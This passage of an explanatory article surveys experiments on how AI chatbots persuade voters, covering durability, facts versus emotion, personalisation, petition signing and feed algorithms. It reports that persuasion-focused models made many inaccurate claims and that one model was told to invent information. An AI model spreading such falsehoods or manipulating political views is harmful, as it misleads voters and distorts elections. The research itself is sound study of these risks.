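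Americans probably moved less than Canadians and Poles because they had already made up their minds about Trump. Lin and colleagues found much larger effects on a less familiar question, a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. A chatbot that argued for the measure raised support among strong opponents by about 15 points, compared with a chatbot that argued for cats over dogs. Only 99 people took part in that comparison.

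The largest set of experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested policies rather than candidates. In these experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a policy before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The average persuasive model raised agreement by 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

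A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of one model, GPT-4o, remained. Lin and colleagues found that Americans kept about a third of their initial change for over a month. But by then, the difference in candidate preference between the people who had talked to each of the two bots was too small to distinguish from chance.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up. The researchers contacted 2,782 people again five to ten months after conversations about British policies. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. A single conversation in spring would therefore have little effect on an autumn election, so a campaign would have to reach people shortly before the vote or keep talking to them.

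### Facts, feelings and knowledge of the person

Ishiguro stresses a machine that understands emotion and knows its reader. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues randomly gave their models one of eight instructions to test what persuades people. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people 8.3 points, while those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them 10.6 points, or 27% more. The storytelling instruction was less effective than the one to use facts. Moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, was less effective than the plain instruction to persuade.

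Lin and colleagues forbade some of their bots to use facts. The gap between rival bots shrank by 5.9 points in Canada and 7.7 in Poland, to about 4.2 and 2.2 points. The Canadian instructions also banned reasoned argument, so the lack of facts alone may not explain the drop there. The bots without facts could still acknowledge a person's views and use analogies and metaphors, which made them somewhat more like storytellers, but they were much less persuasive.

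The 2026 contest with human experts showed that a machine has an advantage in persuading with facts because it can produce more of them, faster. The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The AI still moved people 4.6 points further. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to human speed and length, the number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Human persuaders who said they relied on stories, shared values or sympathetic listening did no better than those who relied on information.

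Many of the AI's claims were wrong. In the 2025 experiments, fact-checking found that 62% of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate when it concentrated on facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. Falsehood itself did not seem to help, since a model told to invent information was no more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on both 2025 studies, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". But a model that makes more claims tends to make more errors, and in the 2026 contest people could barely tell which claims were false. Ishiguro's advice to watch for unearned emotion would not protect readers from false statistics presented without emotion.

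These findings do not rule out persuasion through emotion. Emotional appeals were less persuasive, but they were also rare, because Lin and colleagues had told their standard bots to be respectful and fact-based. None of these experiments tested anything like a novel that makes a reader cry or a years-long friendship with a machine.

Emotion may also matter more when the aim is to make people act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. In two studies with 14,779 people in total, talking with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. Participants counted as having signed only if they entered their names and email addresses on a separate website.

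The second study again compared eight strategies. Facts about the issue, which had been among the best ways to change opinions, were the least effective at getting signatures, though they still added 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies did best, at 23.7 points. Emotional appeals also worked, as did asking people to plan when and how they would act, but the differences between strategies were small, so emotion was not uniquely powerful. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the increase in signatures came mostly from people who already agreed with it. A campaign could therefore use AI to get its supporters to act even if it didn't change anyone's mind.

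AI models were only slightly more persuasive when they had information about the person. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told some models a participant's opinion and the reasons for it, and in some tests added details such as age, gender and party. This increased persuasion by only 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalising added more than one point. In Poland, withholding personal information from the bots reduced the gap by 1.6 points, which could have been chance. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that microtargeted messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

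These results weaken Ishiguro's inference that mapping someone's personality gives power over her vote, but they don't refute it. A chatbot with no file on a voter can still read what she writes and answer her particular objection, so every conversation involves some tailoring. The researchers also worked with a few survey answers, whereas a large company may have years of a person's searches and purchases.

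Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy that worked for Trump's 2016 campaign, made microtargeting notorious by claiming that it could profile American voters psychologically. It had obtained data on millions of Facebook users, most of whom had not agreed to share it. But the company had a commercial reason to exaggerate, and having a person's profile does not prove that a message based on it will change their mind. Later experiments found small gains from tailoring messages, which is a reason to doubt the company's claims. Data may be more useful for deciding whom to contact. A party can benefit from identifying sympathetic people who rarely vote, even if it sends them all the same message.

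### Feeds and echo chambers

Critics often blame recommendation algorithms for echo chambers and for affective polarization, which is dislike and distrust of people who support the other political side. The best-known early tests took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election, in cooperation with their owner, Meta. In one, researchers replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. Users saw different political content and engaged less with the platforms, but their attitudes and polarization did not detectably change, according to *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports that changing how much people saw from sources on their own side had no detectable effect either.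 It adds that experiments showing people more from the opposing side have sometimes reduced polarization and sometimes increased it. If echo chambers were the main cause of polarization, showing people more from the other side should have reduced it more reliably.

Piccardi and colleagues suspected that hostile posts mattered more than agreeable ones. In the summer of 2024, they had 1,256 American users of X, formerly Twitter, install a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds. An AI model identified posts that expressed hostility or contempt for democracy, such as hatred of the other party or support for political violence. The extension left the feeds unchanged for three days. Then, for a week, it moved such posts down some users' feeds and added more of them to other users' feeds.

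People who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. These changes are small, but the researchers calculate that Americans' feelings towards the other party took about three years to shift as much. Users who saw more hostility also reported more anger and sadness while scrolling, and those who saw less reported less. In a survey the day after the experiment ended, the change in feelings about the other party still showed up, but the change in anger and sadness did not. Nobody knows how long the effect lasted after that.

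In 2023, Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks. Among the roughly 1,200 who had previously used the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved opinions to the right. It made them 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, favourably. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who already used it.

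This difference may also explain the Meta results. X's algorithm promoted conservative content, and some users who saw it began to follow conservative activists. They kept following them after the algorithm was off, so they continued to see the activists' posts. An experiment that only switches an algorithm off, as Meta's did, can therefore miss an influence the algorithm has already had.

X's algorithm did not change affective polarization, but this is compatible with Piccardi and colleagues' result because the two experiments tested different changes. Piccardi and colleagues' extension removed about 90% of the most hostile posts, while Gauthier and colleagues compared two ordinary feeds, both of which could contain plenty of hostility. Together, the experiments suggest that an algorithm can change people's views on issues without making them hate their opponents more, and that seeing many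 hostile posts can increase that hatred. Neither result requires an echo chamber. But both come from American users of one platform, and the University of St.Gallen points out that party loyalty may take longer than seven weeks to change.

### From a paid experiment to an election

Small effects can still decide a close election. Suppose a million people vote, and Ana is on course to beat Ben by 501,000 votes to 499,000. Ben's campaign uses chatbots to talk to 10% of the voters, or 100,000 people, and 2% of those switch from Ana to Ben. That is 2,000 people, or 0.2% of all voters. Each switch takes a vote from Ana and gives one to Ben, so the margin moves by 4,000 votes, or 0.4 percentage points, and Ben wins by 501,000 to 499,000. If Ana had been ahead by 520,000 to 480,000, she would still have won comfortably, by 518,000 to 482,000.

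Ana could also still win the close race if the conversations took place a month before the vote and only 36% of the switches lasted. Ben would then gain 720 voters, and Ana would win by 560 votes. Her campaign could also run its own chatbots. If it won back 2,000 voters, the two efforts would cancel out and the original result would stand. But the effects would be unequal if one side had better software, more money or an easier group of voters to persuade. The American, Canadian and Polish experiments don't show what happens when a voter hears from both sides, because each participant talked to only one bot.

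A 2% switch is plausible among people who finish a conversation. In the American experiment, the share who said they would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after talking to the pro-Harris bot, though some of those who switched may have been undecided rather than Trump supporters. Reaching 10% of the electorate would be harder. The British conversations in the 2026 contest typically lasted 14 minutes, and the participants had agreed to take part in a paid study, whereas most voters can close the window.

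Voters might also be more suspicious of a campaign's chatbot than participants were of a researcher's. Participants in the candidate experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), but the American instructions described it as neutral and non-judgemental. Suspicion may not protect voters much, though. The researchers who ran the contest with the debaters say that labelling a message as AI-generated has not so far made it less persuasive.

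A campaign may not need to seek voters out, because hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that this could give power to the companies that supply the AI, even if every party had equal access to it. A company could decide which positions its models can be used to argue for. Even if rival campaigns renting the same software offset each other's efforts, they could not offset a bias built into it.
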